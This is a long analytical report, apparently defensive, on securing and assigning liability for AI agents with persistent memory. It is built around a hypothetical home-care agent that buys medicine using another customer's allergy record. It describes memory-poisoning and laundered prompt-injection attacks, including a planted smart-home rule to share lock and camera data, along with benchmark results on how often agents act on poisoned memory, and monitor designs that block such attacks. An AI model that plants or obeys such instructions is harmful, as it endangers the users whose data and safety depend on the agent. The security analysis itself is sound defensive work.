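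The proof assumes that the monitor labels every record correctly. The monitor must know which channel a record came through, and the channel must be what it appears to be. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the tool's false output receives a trusted label. Louck relies on the two-source rule to limit the damage, but that rule applies only when an untrusted record led to the action. A value that comes directly from one compromised trusted tool needs no confirmation, so it is very important to choose carefully which tools to trust.

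A correctly labeled record can also be false. If customer 41's daughter wrongly tells the coordinator that her mother has no allergies, the record's origin is still a user, so it can support an order. A memory service usually stores what its own model has extracted, which may include inferences. The developer would have to decide whether such a record counts as the coordinator's statement, which would treat a guess as fact, or as the model's, which would require a person to confirm routine orders.

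In tests on eight models, attackers got an undefended agent to take a harmful action in 84% of direct attempts and 68% of laundered ones. A filter that scored content stopped the direct attempts but none of the laundered ones. Tracing each record's links reduced the success rate of laundered attempts to 47%. The origin-bound monitor reduced both rates to zero and still allowed every legitimate action that had proper confirmation. The legitimate actions are the more informative result, because the test gave the monitor correct labels, and with correct labels its rule necessarily blocks the attacks. When Louck removed the route for confirming outside information, success on ordinary tasks fell from 96% to 77%.

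A separate test used Mem0's software, whose model rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 runs without the monitor and in none with it, while 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through either way. The labels survived this rewriting because the monitor kept them in its own log, so a developer could use this approach with a rented memory service without waiting for the provider to adopt it. A practical difficulty is knowing which retrieved record led the model to a particular order. Louck's main test supplied that information, but a real agent would have to track each value from the memory to the tool call.

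If records leave the developer's machines, the labels should also be signed. For customer 41, the signature should cover the text, her customer number, the origin and the date. When the provider's model rewrites the text, the old signature no longer matches, so the provider would sign the new version and list the records it came from. This list is similar to a software provenance statement, but it traces the text to conversations instead of tracing software to source code.

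Including the customer number in the signed data would also have caught the mix-up with customer 417. The wrong record would have arrived with a valid signature for 417 while the agent was working for customer 41, so the software could have rejected it before it reached the model. This check works whether the mix-up came from the software firm's missing slash or a fault at the provider, but it would fail if the software had originally filed and signed the record under the wrong number.

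### Tying an agent's identity to its tools

Firms that deal with an agent may also be unable to tell when its skills have changed. The medical supplier may have approved the home-care company's agent when it had one ordering skill and have no way of knowing that the agent has since gained five more.

Two proposals from 2025 detect changes to an agent's components. *ETDI*, by Manish Bhatt and colleagues, has each tool's provider sign every version of the tool's definition, including its description and permissions. If a definition changes, the agent's software detects the change and prompts the user to approve the tool again. *Agentic JWT*, by Abhishek Goswami, computes a single hash from the agent's instructions, tools and settings and uses it as part of the agent's identity. A service that receives a request can compare this hash with the one on file and refuse an agent that has changed.

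ETDI suits the user who installed the tool, since it shows which tool changed and how. An outside firm like the supplier doesn't need those details and may have no right to see them, so the single hash suits it better. But the single hash is more brittle, because even correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions would change the agent's identity. An agent that picks up tools as it works would hardly have a stable identity. The home-care agent has few tools and planned releases, so registering each new hash with the supplier would be manageable.

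Both proposals protect descriptions, so if a tool's provider changes the program but not its definition, the signature and hash stay the same. Neither proposal covers the contents of the agent's memory, which can alter the agent's behaviour as much as a new tool would.

### Promises that no file can prove

The home-care company most needs to know whether the memory provider deletes records when it should and keeps different customers' records separate. Both depend on how the provider's systems operate from day to day, so the company can't verify them by checking a file's hash. It can accept the provider's own statement (self-attestation), ask for an independent audit, or test the service itself.

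A recent case shows that a sincere promise can be far from true. The gateway OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many inference providers, the companies that run AI models on their own machines. Some offer zero data retention, meaning they should not store requests or answers. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million test prompts to AI services. Each contained a unique web link and a fake key to an Amazon cloud account. Since each key appeared in only one prompt, anyone who tried it must have read that prompt or a copy of it.

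According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), intruders had been stealing data from inside three providers, with the first theft starting in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. Some of the stolen requests were marked for zero retention, but "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," wrote HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer. In the largest breach, the thieves copied requests as they arrived, including some that the provider rejected before any model ran. Deleting data quickly doesn't protect against this kind of theft.

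Other findings involved no break-in. Sellers on a marketplace for cheap model access turned on logging and read the traffic. One gateway forwarded some requests to that marketplace without telling customers. The Hacker News also reports that an unnamed Chinese AI lab fetched links from about two-thirds of the test requests marked for no data collection or zero retention.

In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses through which providers offer particular models. Some of these endpoints had shown problems, and others lost the label as a precaution. OpenRouter notified customers who might be affected and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is now building tests like Dragos's to run continuously, and providers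 must pass validation before they get the label back.

That is a sensible response, but it also shows that the label was previously based on something weaker. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that OpenRouter had not named the three removed providers by 1 December. It links to public notices from three providers but does not say whether they are the same three. A firm that uses one of the removed providers through another gateway may therefore not know to ask questions.

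*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the affair, reports an explanation from MiniMax, a Chinese model company. MiniMax's security monitoring had copied links out of some requests, including zero-retention requests, stored them in a security log and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has since switched the mechanism off on the routes it identified and deleted the links, and says it found no other disclosure to third parties. If MiniMax's explanation is right, one team promised not to keep data while another team's tool kept some of it for good reasons. This should worry anyone who relies on written policies, because an executive could have signed the zero-retention promise honestly without knowing that it was being broken.

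A memory provider can make the same mistake. It stores customers' records on purpose, so to delete one it has to remove it from the main database, the search index, the backups, the error logs and any copies its suppliers have kept.

### The American self-attestation requirement

The US government tried self-attestation on a large scale after the SolarWinds attack, when it wanted assurance about how its suppliers made their software. In September 2022, OMB issued memorandum M-22-18. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) explains that the memorandum required federal agencies to obtain a statement from software producers about their development practices. CISA completed a standard form for these statements in March 2024. A senior executive had to sign the form and confirm, among other things, that the company protected its build systems,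 kept provenance data for its code and checked for vulnerabilities. A supplier could instead submit an assessment by an approved outside assessor.

The requirement lasted less than two years after the form appeared. In January 2026, OMB issued M-26-05, which withdrew M-22-18 and a companion memorandum and made each agency head responsible for deciding what assurance to demand. According to Crowell's *Software De-Simplified*, OMB's reasons were that the form had put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored insecure hardware. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) notes that agencies may still use the form and must still keep complete inventories of their software and hardware.

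OMB's concern about compliance was reasonable, because a signed form contains no evidence that a buyer can test. SolarWinds could probably have signed one in good faith while intruders were inside its build system. But requirements tailored to each agency are no better proven. They may also force a supplier to answer a different questionnaire for every agency, and a small agency loses the bargaining power of making the same demand as the others. The form was also more useful after a failure than before one, because a named executive had made specific statements to the federal government. Knowingly making a false statement to the government can be a crime, which gave companies a reason to check before signing.

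The form would have been of limited use for a memory service in any case, because it covered how a company develops software, not how long a hosted service keeps a customer's records or whether it might return them to someone else.

### Audits and tests

An outside auditor can inspect parts of a provider's operations that the customer can't see. The report American software firms most often show buyers is the SOC 2. In a Type 1 report, an accountant examines whether the firm's controls are well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also samples several months of records to see whether the controls worked. For a memory provider, the controls tested could include deletion of data from backups.

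A buyer should read the scope of a SOC 2 report before relying on it. The report always covers security, but the provider chooses whether to include privacy, confidentiality, availability and processing integrity. Processing integrity concerns whether a system produces complete and accurate results, so it is the category most relevant to whether customer 41 gets her own allergy record. A provider can truthfully advertise a SOC 2 report that leaves it out. The report may also exclude the provider's own suppliers, such as the company whose model writes the memory records.

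| Method | Deletion | Customer separation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The provider states its rule | The provider describes its design | May be wrong in good faith |
| Outside audit | Auditor samples deletions, possibly including backups | Auditor examines access controls and settings | Covers a past period and a chosen scope |
| Customer's own test | Delete an invented record, then search for it | Store a record for one invented customer, then search as another | Cannot see backups or internal logs |

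Testing is the cheapest of these methods for the home-care agent. The software firm could create two invented customers, numbered 9041 and 90417, so that the second number begins with the first. It would give 90417 an allergy that no real person has and then search as 9041. If the allergy appears, the search is returning another customer's record, and the firm should check its own settings before accusing the provider. It could repeat the test before each release and whenever the provider announces a change. To test deletion, it would erase an invented record and search for it in several wordings over the following days, since a record can disappear from a list but remain in the search index.

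The firm could also do as Dragos did and store a fake key in an invented customer's record. If anyone tries the key, the firm will know that someone has read the memory. But if nobody tries it, that is only weak evidence that the memory hasn't been read. A thief may collect records for months without trying any keys, and a provider's employee who reads health notes out of curiosity has no reason to try one.

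Passing the separation test many times gives only limited assurance. If 3,000 searches return no wrong record, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate of random errors is below 1 in 1,000. Suppose the home-care company's agent searches the memory of each of its 400 customers three times a day. At 8,400 searches a week, an error rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still mean about eight mix-ups a week. The calculation also assumes that errors are random, but Mem0's faults affected particular databases and kinds of filter, and a test on two invented customers could easily miss such faults. Checking the signed customer number on every record the service returns avoids the sampling problem because it covers every search for real customers.

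## Reporting a failure and repairing the agent

Even careful testing will miss some faults, so a company that uses an agent needs a plan for when the agent harms somebody. The usual plan for ordinary software is to install the fix and change the passwords, but this may not be enough for an agent, because false information can remain in its memory after the fix. The firms that supplied its parts may also blame one another.

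### The first steps

Suppose the home-care company learns on a Tuesday morning that customer 41 is in hospital. The company and the software firm that built its agent could then take the following steps.

1. Stop the agent from acting. The company suspends the agent's access to the ordering account, which is safer than telling the model to stop ordering. It cancels pending orders, and its staff take over the medicine reminders by phone, because customers still need their tablets. The software firm also stops the agent from writing new memory records.
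2. Preserve the evidence. The firm copies the memory records, logs, settings and skill files before anyone corrects them. It also asks the memory provider in writing to keep its own logs, since some evidence expires, such as the old versions in Anthropic's memory stores.
3. Find the component that failed. The component list shows what could have gone wrong, and the logs narrow it down.
4. Notify people. Customers who may be in danger come first, then the memory provider and any authority that sets a deadline. This often has to happen before anyone has finished step 3.
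5. Repair the software and the memory, which are separate jobs.
6. Confirm the repair. The firm repeats the failed request while the agent is still unable to place real orders. It searches the memory for the false information in several wordings, and checks that the correct records are still there.

Step 3 depends on logs that may not exist. Lotfi and colleagues point out that logging agents' activity is neither standardised nor mandatory, costs money and raises privacy problems. But they also argue that agents could become easier to audit than the human processes they replace, since software can record every step it takes.

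### Records that show whose fault it was

The table lists the records an investigator would want, with what each would contain in the home-care case.

| Record | Who can keep it | In the home-care case |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text, its location and its earlier versions | Memory provider | "User is allergic to latex and has no medicine allergies", in customer 417's folder |
| Who or what wrote it, and from which conversation | Memory provider | The provider's model, from a conversation about customer 417 |
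| Each search: the path requested, the records returned and the time | Memory provider, and the software firm at its own end | A search for customer 41 that returned customer 417's record |
| The full prompt and the model's reply | Software firm | The wrong record, followed by a request for the cold remedy |
| The skill's version, hash and permissions at the time | Software firm | The same files as on 3 November, with permission to submit orders |
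| The action itself | Home-care company and its supplier | The supplier's confirmation of the order |

The investigator can work backwards from the harm. The supplier's confirmation matches the model's request, so the ordering skill passed the order on correctly. The prompt contains the statement about latex and medicine allergies, so the model relied on what it had received. The stored copy is in customer 417's folder, where it belongs.

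That leaves the search. If the software firm's log shows a path ending in "41" without the final slash, the firm made the mistake, unless the provider's client library dropped the slash. If the path ended in "41/" and the service still returned customer 417's record, the provider made the mistake. The log has to capture the request as it leaves the firm's machine, because the library that sends it could have changed it.

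Now suppose that neither the provider nor the software firm kept a log of searches. The settings file still shows whether the firm included the slash. If the slash is missing, the firm is probably responsible. If it is there, the library may have dropped it, the service may have ignored it, or the service may never have returned customer 417's record and the model invented the lack of allergies. Repeating the search would prove little, because the memory has since changed and the provider's software may have too.

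It would also be unclear whether Customer 41's own aspirin record came back alongside the wrong one. If it did, the model had the warning and failed to use it. Nor could anyone say how many other customers had received a stranger's records.

The software firm can close most of this gap by logging every request and response itself. Linking the entries by hash, as in Louck's proposal, makes the log harder to edit without detection, which helps if a provider claims the firm could have altered it. The log would still cover only the firm's own customers. It would also be full of health information, so the firm should limit who can read it and how long to keep it.

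### The Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines

The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act have applied since 11 September 2026, although most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. These duties cover two kinds of event, and ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the deadlines for each.

| | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A flaw in a product that, on reliable evidence, a malicious actor has exploited | An event that harms, or could harm, a product's protection of important data or functions, or that could introduce malicious code |
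| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within one month after the 72-hour notification |

The manufacturer sends each report through a single online platform, which passes it to a national computer security team and normally to ENISA at the same time. The early warning can be very short. The notification adds a first assessment and any measures that users can take, and the final report covers the severity and the cause.

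A customer complaint or a news story can trigger a manufacturer's reporting deadlines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The duty to report also covers products that the manufacturer no longer supports, which could matter for discontinued software such as Mem0's OpenMemory. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. If nobody produces one, the final report is never due, although the national team can ask for an interim report.

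The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the national team may inform them if the manufacturer is too slow, and the mere act of reporting does not increase anyone's liability. A manufacturer may still worry that its report will help someone sue.

### Who has to report

The duty to report falls on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A firm that assembles bought-in components into a new product is the manufacturer of the whole, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary of guidance that the European Commission published in July 2026. The software firm would therefore report for the home-care agent, provided the agent counts as a product. It does if the home-care company installs it on its own machines, but generally not if coordinators only reach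 it through a web browser. The home-care company is a user and has no duty to report under the Act. Anyone may report voluntarily, but when ENISA updated its page in October 2026, the platform did not yet accept voluntary reports.

A software firm has to report a flaw in another supplier's component only if an attacker has exploited it in the firm's own product. So a flaw in a popular memory library would not automatically require a report from every firm that uses it.

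A hosted memory service is probably outside the Act on its own, because customers access it remotely and never install it. The Act covers remote processing that a product needs to work, but only if the product's manufacturer designed the processing or was responsible for its design. The software firm only rents the memory service, so the service doesn't count as part of the firm's product under this rule.

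The provider's client library complicates this. Customers install the library, it is useless without the hosted service, and the same provider designed both. The service could therefore count as part of the library as a product, and the provider would have to report. This depends on whether a free library counts as a commercial supply. The Act's introduction lists an intention to make money from other services as one sign of commercial activity, and selling memory subscriptions looks like a clear example. Until a court or regulator decides, an agent developer should put a duty to notify in the contract. Larger memory providers may also have to report incidents under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which covers cloud services run by medium-sized and large companies.

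The position of a self-hosted library such as Mem0's is also unclear. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary of the guidance, explains that a company offering free and paid versions of open-source software is only a "steward" of the free version. But free software can count as a commercial product if its maker uses it to make money from something else. Manufacturers already have a reporting duty, while stewards have none until 11 December 2027. The guidance isn't legally binding, so a company that chooses the more convenient reading takes a risk.

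Skills fit the Act worst. The Act defines software as consisting of "computer code", and a page of English instructions is hardly code, even though it can direct an agent to empty an account. The ordering skill also contains a script, which is code. But the skill's unknown author seems to have given it away, and under the guidance a private individual who publishes free software has no duties. Hosting the skill doesn't by itself make the marketplace a distributor. If somebody had added hostile instructions to the skill, only the software firm might have had a duty to report, for an incident in its own agent.

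The accident that put customer 41 in hospital might not require a report from anyone. No attacker was involved, so it was not an exploited vulnerability. The definition of a severe incident is broad enough to cover a service that mixes up health records, but a recital reprinted in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) describes severe incidents as ones that affect how the manufacturer develops, produces or maintains its product. Its example is an attacker who gets malicious code into a manufacturer's updates, which is very different from an accident caused by a missing slash. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but does not override it.

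This is understandable in a cybersecurity law, but it means an agent can seriously injure someone without the firm having to report it to the authorities under this Act. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation may fill part of the gap. It has its own 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches of personal data, and using one customer's health record for another customer could be such a breach.

### Ruflo and the limits of a patch

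Ruflo is open-source software for running groups of coding agents. The security company Noma found that Ruflo's default installation accepted commands over a network without a login. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-59726*, an attacker could run programs on the server, read the keys for paid model services, and poison the stored patterns the agents learn from. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.

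Ruflo fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Noma disclosing it on 30 June 2026, according to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026). The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026), followed on 9 July, so a developer who relied on vulnerability databases would have heard about the flaw more than a week after the fix.

Debian's *CVE-2026-59726* lists 3.16.3 as the fixed version. Installing it fixes the vulnerability but doesn't correct anything an intruder has already written to the memory. An agent on a fully updated server could keep following a planted pattern for months, and checking the version number would not reveal the problem.

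SC Media therefore lists three more steps: replace the keys, check the memory for tampering, and rebuild the software from a clean container image. Rebuilding removes any malicious program the intruder left. But operators usually keep an agent's database outside the container so that it survives a rebuild, and a poisoned pattern in the database would survive too. Checking the memory is the hardest of the three steps unless the system recorded who wrote each pattern.

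### How often repair works

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can clean up a poisoned memory. It tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with three language models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5. Each agent used either its own built-in memory or one of three others (Mem0, a version of Mem0 that links related names and topics, and A-MEM). The benchmark ran each of the 24 combinations on 310 invented cases from office work, programming and daily life.

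Each case had three stages. First, the agent met a harmful instruction during an ordinary task, for example in a file. Next, it received a new task that gave it a reason to recall the instruction. Separately, the agent was given another copy of the poisoned memory and asked to repair it.

On average, the harmful instruction persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases. In 50.3% of all cases, the agent later recalled it, relied on it and produced the harmful result. Most attacks that reached memory but then failed did so because the agent recalled the instruction but didn't act on it. Once an instruction was in memory, GPT-5.5 produced the harmful result more often than either of the other two models in seven of the eight pairings of agent and memory system.

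In one case, the planted rule was that a smart-home agent should share information about locks, cameras and the home network with an after-sales group without asking again. The agent followed it in all four combinations that Chen and colleagues examined closely. One memory system had stored the rule as a line in a text file, and another as a database row. The linked version of Mem0 had also created separate entries for the names and topics in the rule, and A-MEM had added keywords and tags written by a model. Someone removing the rule therefore has to find everything the system made from it, as well as the original text.

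Repair succeeded in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases. Agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3% of these cases, but kept all the memories they were supposed to keep in only 62.5%. At the home-care company, an agent that deleted a false statement about aspirin could easily delete the real allergy warning too.

Repair success depended heavily on the combination of model, memory system and agent. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, repair succeeded 93% of the time in OpenClaw and 24% in Hermes. A provider therefore cannot promise reliable repair without knowing which agent will use its service, and a test with a different agent is of little use to a buyer.

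The request to repair the memory was the same in every case and did not identify the harmful record. An investigator who already knows which record is false should do much better, so the 56.1% result is mainly a reason not to ask the agent to repair its own memory. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per combination, and most of the results were judged by a model that agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

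### Deletion, rollback and rebuilding

| Method | What it requires | What it can lose or leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the bad records | Knowing which records are bad | Leaves summaries and rewritten copies that nobody has found |
| Roll back to a snapshot | A copy of the memory from before the failure | Loses everything true that the agent has learned since, and restores records that customers had asked the company to erase |
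| Rebuild from trusted sources | A reliable source outside the memory | Loses whatever only the memory held, and takes the most work |

The firm should delete a planted sentence, but it should keep the record that caused the home-care accident, because customer 417 really is allergic to latex. It should instead remove the records that the service wrote afterwards, such as a note that customer 41 needs latex-free gloves. With Mem0's add-only design, the firm also has to check that a deletion hasn't brought back an outdated record.

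The software firm can do a rollback without identifying every bad record, but it needs to know when the mix-ups began. If the provider has no log of searches, the firm cannot tell and might restore a snapshot that already contains their effects. The firm must also repeat any erasure that customers requested after the snapshot was taken.

The home-care company could rebuild the records from its own care file, which lists allergies and medicines but not customer 41's preference for morning deliveries. Extracting the records again from old conversations would recover more, but one of those conversations may contain the false statement, and the model may make new errors.

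The company can treat different records differently. It could rebuild allergies and medicines from the care file, delete the records that came from the mistaken orders, and leave delivery preferences alone, since a wrong delivery time does little harm. If each record has a reliable label of its origin, the company could instead roll back the whole memory and then restore the later records that came from trusted sources. This would lose the least information, but the company would need to have kept the labels from the start.

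### Recalling a plugin or a memory

A product recall works when the maker can identify the faulty batch and reach the people who have it. A security advisory for software similarly lists the affected versions and the fix. Both approaches carry over fairly well to plugins, because a version number or hash can serve as the batch number. But installed copies keep running after a marketplace removes a plugin, as they did with postmark-mcp, so agents would also need to check a list of withdrawn hashes at startup and block any match.

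Copies of a false memory record are hard to trace because the wording changes as the record spreads and there is no batch number to search for. The false statement may be in a summary, another agent's memory, an email to the supplier or a coordinator's notes. A search for the exact text or its hash would miss most of these. The software firm can trace copies inside the memory if each new record lists the records it came from. To trace copies outside the memory, it needs a list of the messages and orders the agent sent.

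A memory provider could still issue a useful advisory by giving the dates when the fault was active, the part of the service affected, and a way to find the records written or returned in that period. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, notices to users should already be machine-readable where appropriate, so the developer's software could search for these records automatically. The notice wouldn't have to contain anyone's health information.

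If the provider kept a log of searches, it could tell the software firm in the notice exactly which searches returned another customer's records. Otherwise it would have to warn every customer, and most of them would spend days checking memories that had nothing wrong with them. Even a precise notice won't reach everyone who was given the wrong information. A coordinator who saw the wrong record may have told customer 41's daughter that aspirin is safe, and somebody will have to phone her to correct this.

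## Who must pay under European law

If customer 41 lives in the EU, her strongest claim for her time in hospital is probably under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It imposes strict liability, so she has to show that a defective product injured her but not that anyone was careless. The home-care company cannot use the Directive to recover the money it lost on latex-free supplies that it could not return, because the Directive compensates only individuals. The company has to rely on its contracts and on national law.

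### Which agents the new rules cover

The Directive applies to products that reach the EU market, or first go into use there, after 8 December 2026. The original text set the start date one day later, but the previous law, from 1985, covered only products supplied before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product released on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

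An agent supplied in November 2026 stays under the 1985 law, which did not make clear whether software is a product. However, an older product may come under the new rules if it is substantially modified after they take effect, according to *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day. Unless product-safety law has its own test, a modification is substantial if it both changes what the product does in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment and adds or increases a danger. Giving a reminder agent the power to order medicines would probably qualify.

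Under recital 40, an AI system's continuous learning can also amount to a substantial modification. It is unclear whether an agent "learns" in this sense as its memory fills up. A developer that planned for memory from the start could argue that it foresaw the change.

Customer 41 would sue under her own country's version of the Directive, if it has adopted one. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many member states will miss it. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws and five with no known public progress. Germany finished in October. Austria's parliament still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Sweden's proposed law would apply only from 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till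 en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the country has put it into national law. In countries that miss the deadline, courts would have to apply their existing law, reading it in line with the Directive as far as they can. The rest of this section assumes that the home-care agent is new enough for the Directive to cover it and that customer 41's country has adopted the rules.

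### Products, components and control

Software is a product under the Directive, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud, and its developer is its manufacturer. The software firm is therefore the manufacturer of the home-care agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer. The home-care company only uses the agent, so it normally falls outside the Directive. If the agent wrote to customers as the company's own branded assistant, a court might have to decide whether the company had presented itself as the manufacturer.

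A component is anything, tangible or not, that is integrated into a product or connected with it. This includes a "related service", which is a digital service the product needs to perform one of its functions. The recitals give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. A hosted memory fits this definition well, because the agent cannot look up an allergy without it.

The memory provider might still argue that Article 8 doesn't cover it. The article lists who is liable, and it mentions the manufacturer of a defective component but not the provider of a related service, although the definitions mention both. The argument looks weak, because the definition of a component includes related services and the program that searches the records is software in any case, but no court has ruled on it.

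A component's maker shares liability only if the component was within the "manufacturer's control". The manufacturer has control if it integrates the component or consents to someone else doing so. The software firm chose and connected the memory service, so this condition is easily met. It would be harder to meet if the home-care company had attached its own memory service. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it.

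Presenting a third party's component as part of the product counts as consent. The recitals give the example of a smart television advertised with a video app that the buyer has to download from another company's website. The television's maker is liable for the app alongside the app's maker. Advertising that an agent "works with 500 plugins" falls somewhere between this example and a mere recommendation, and a court would have to look at how the developer presented the plugins.

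### Customer 41's claim when the memory is hosted

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, the needs of the intended users, the product's ability to learn, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A warning alone does not make an unsafe product safe. An agent that buys medicine for elderly people seems clearly defective if it uses a stranger's allergy record.

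Her claim against the software firm does not depend on who was responsible for the slash. If the firm left it out, the firm's own settings made the agent defective. If the provider's software mishandled a correct path, a defective component made the agent defective, and the firm, as manufacturer, is liable for components within its control. The firm cannot defend itself by showing that it chose a reputable provider.

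Her claim against the memory provider depends on who omitted the slash. If the fault was in the provider's software, the provider and the software firm are jointly and severally liable, so she may claim her whole loss from either. If the firm omitted the slash, the provider has a defence under Article 11, which exempts a component's maker from liability when the fault lies in the design of the finished product or in the instructions its manufacturer gave.

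She could answer that a service in which "41" also matches "417" is itself unsafe. A court has to consider reasonably foreseeable use, and developers will predictably forget a slash sometimes. The provider would point to its documentation, but that might not be enough, since a warning does not cure a defect, particularly if the provider could have made the safe setting the default. This would be a new question for a court.

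The company that supplied the language model could be a third defendant. If customer 41's aspirin record was retrieved along with the wrong one and the model did not use it, the model may also be a defective component.

When a memory provider is outside the EU, as many are, the injured person may also claim from the importer or from the provider's authorised representative in the EU. An importer is whoever places a foreign product on the EU market. That definition is easy to apply to physical goods but harder to apply to a service that runs on American servers. The importer might be the software firm that built the service into a European product, or there might not be one.

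### When the software works but the record is false

Information is not a product under the Directive. This matters for the home-care agent's other possible failure, in which the memory service saves a false claim about aspirin from an online review and later returns it unchanged.

In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case under the old law. A newspaper's health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A memory provider could argue that it too only delivered somebody else's words.

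The newspaper comparison helps the provider more than the software firm, because a newspaper reader decides what to do with the advice, whereas the agent placed the order itself. Recital 32 makes a manufacturer liable for harmful behaviour if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Customer 41 could therefore argue that the agent was defective because it was ready to buy medicine based on a web page, without addressing whether the record was true. To claim against the provider, she would need to identify a defect in its software, such as a design that discards each record's source.

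A liable company owes her the same amount even if someone planted the false record deliberately. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the company's liability when that act and a defect together cause the damage, and the recitals apply this rule to attackers who exploit a security weakness. She still has to establish that there was a defect.

Skills raise the same problem, because a skill is mostly English text. The Directive does not define software, so a court would have to decide whether instructions that a model follows are software or information. An injured person could usually avoid the question by suing the agent's maker, but the maker would face it when trying to recover the money from the skill's author.

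### Evidence and presumptions

Customer 41 has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She has never seen the agent's settings or logs, and the Directive helps her in two ways.

Under Article 9, once the claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. In Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026*, the law firm Freshfields expects this to include design documents, source code and test reports. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if the evidence includes thousands of lines of search logs.

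She may have to disclose evidence too, if a defendant shows that it needs the evidence to answer her claim. But Article 9 covers only the parties to the lawsuit. If she sues only the software firm, any access to the memory provider's logs would depend on national procedure, which is a practical reason to sue both companies. Article 9 also covers only evidence that a party has, so a court cannot order a provider to hand over searches it never logged.

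Article 10 allows a court to presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant withholds evidence it had to disclose |
| The product was defective | It broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| The product was defective | It obviously malfunctioned in normal use |
| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect |
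| A defect, a causal link, or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and what she has to prove is likely |

A court can also presume a defect when a log is missing, but only if the law required the product to keep one. No such requirement exists for most agents. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A court would have to decide whether an agent buying aspirin for someone with a recorded aspirin allergy is comparable.

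The last row probably helps her most. Under recital 48, someone injured by an AI system does not have to explain how it works or why its workings make proof difficult. In a claim against the software firm, she needs to show only that the agent as a whole was probably defective, and the order itself suggests that it was.

The presumption may not help her against the memory provider. If the settings file is lost and nobody logged the search, a missing slash and a fault in the service would be about equally good explanations, and a court might not find either one "likely". The strength of her claim against the provider would then depend on records that other companies kept.

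Companies, as potential defendants, also worry about this provision. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on these presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Countries may also apply the provision differently. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties" in their proposals, and that courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this.

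### Later defects and the other defences

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. Article 11 removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a related service within the manufacturer's control, or from a missing update needed for safety. Without this exception, the defence would be very useful to manufacturers of agents, because an agent's hosted parts keep changing.

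If the memory provider changes how it stores corrections, as Mem0 did in April 2026, and the home-care agent starts using outdated allergy records, the software firm remains liable. It has changed nothing itself, but it agreed to the connection. The provider cannot use the defence either, because it controls its own updates. A 30-day change notice, like the one in the agent's component record, gives the firm time to test a change that could make it liable.

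The Directive makes the manufacturer liable if a product causes harm because a necessary update was missing, but it creates no general duty to supply updates. The manufacturer is not liable if it supplied the update and the owner did not install it.

Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. It would not help much with a mix-up of customer records or with memory poisoning, since researchers and vendors have published accounts of both. Countries may restrict this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

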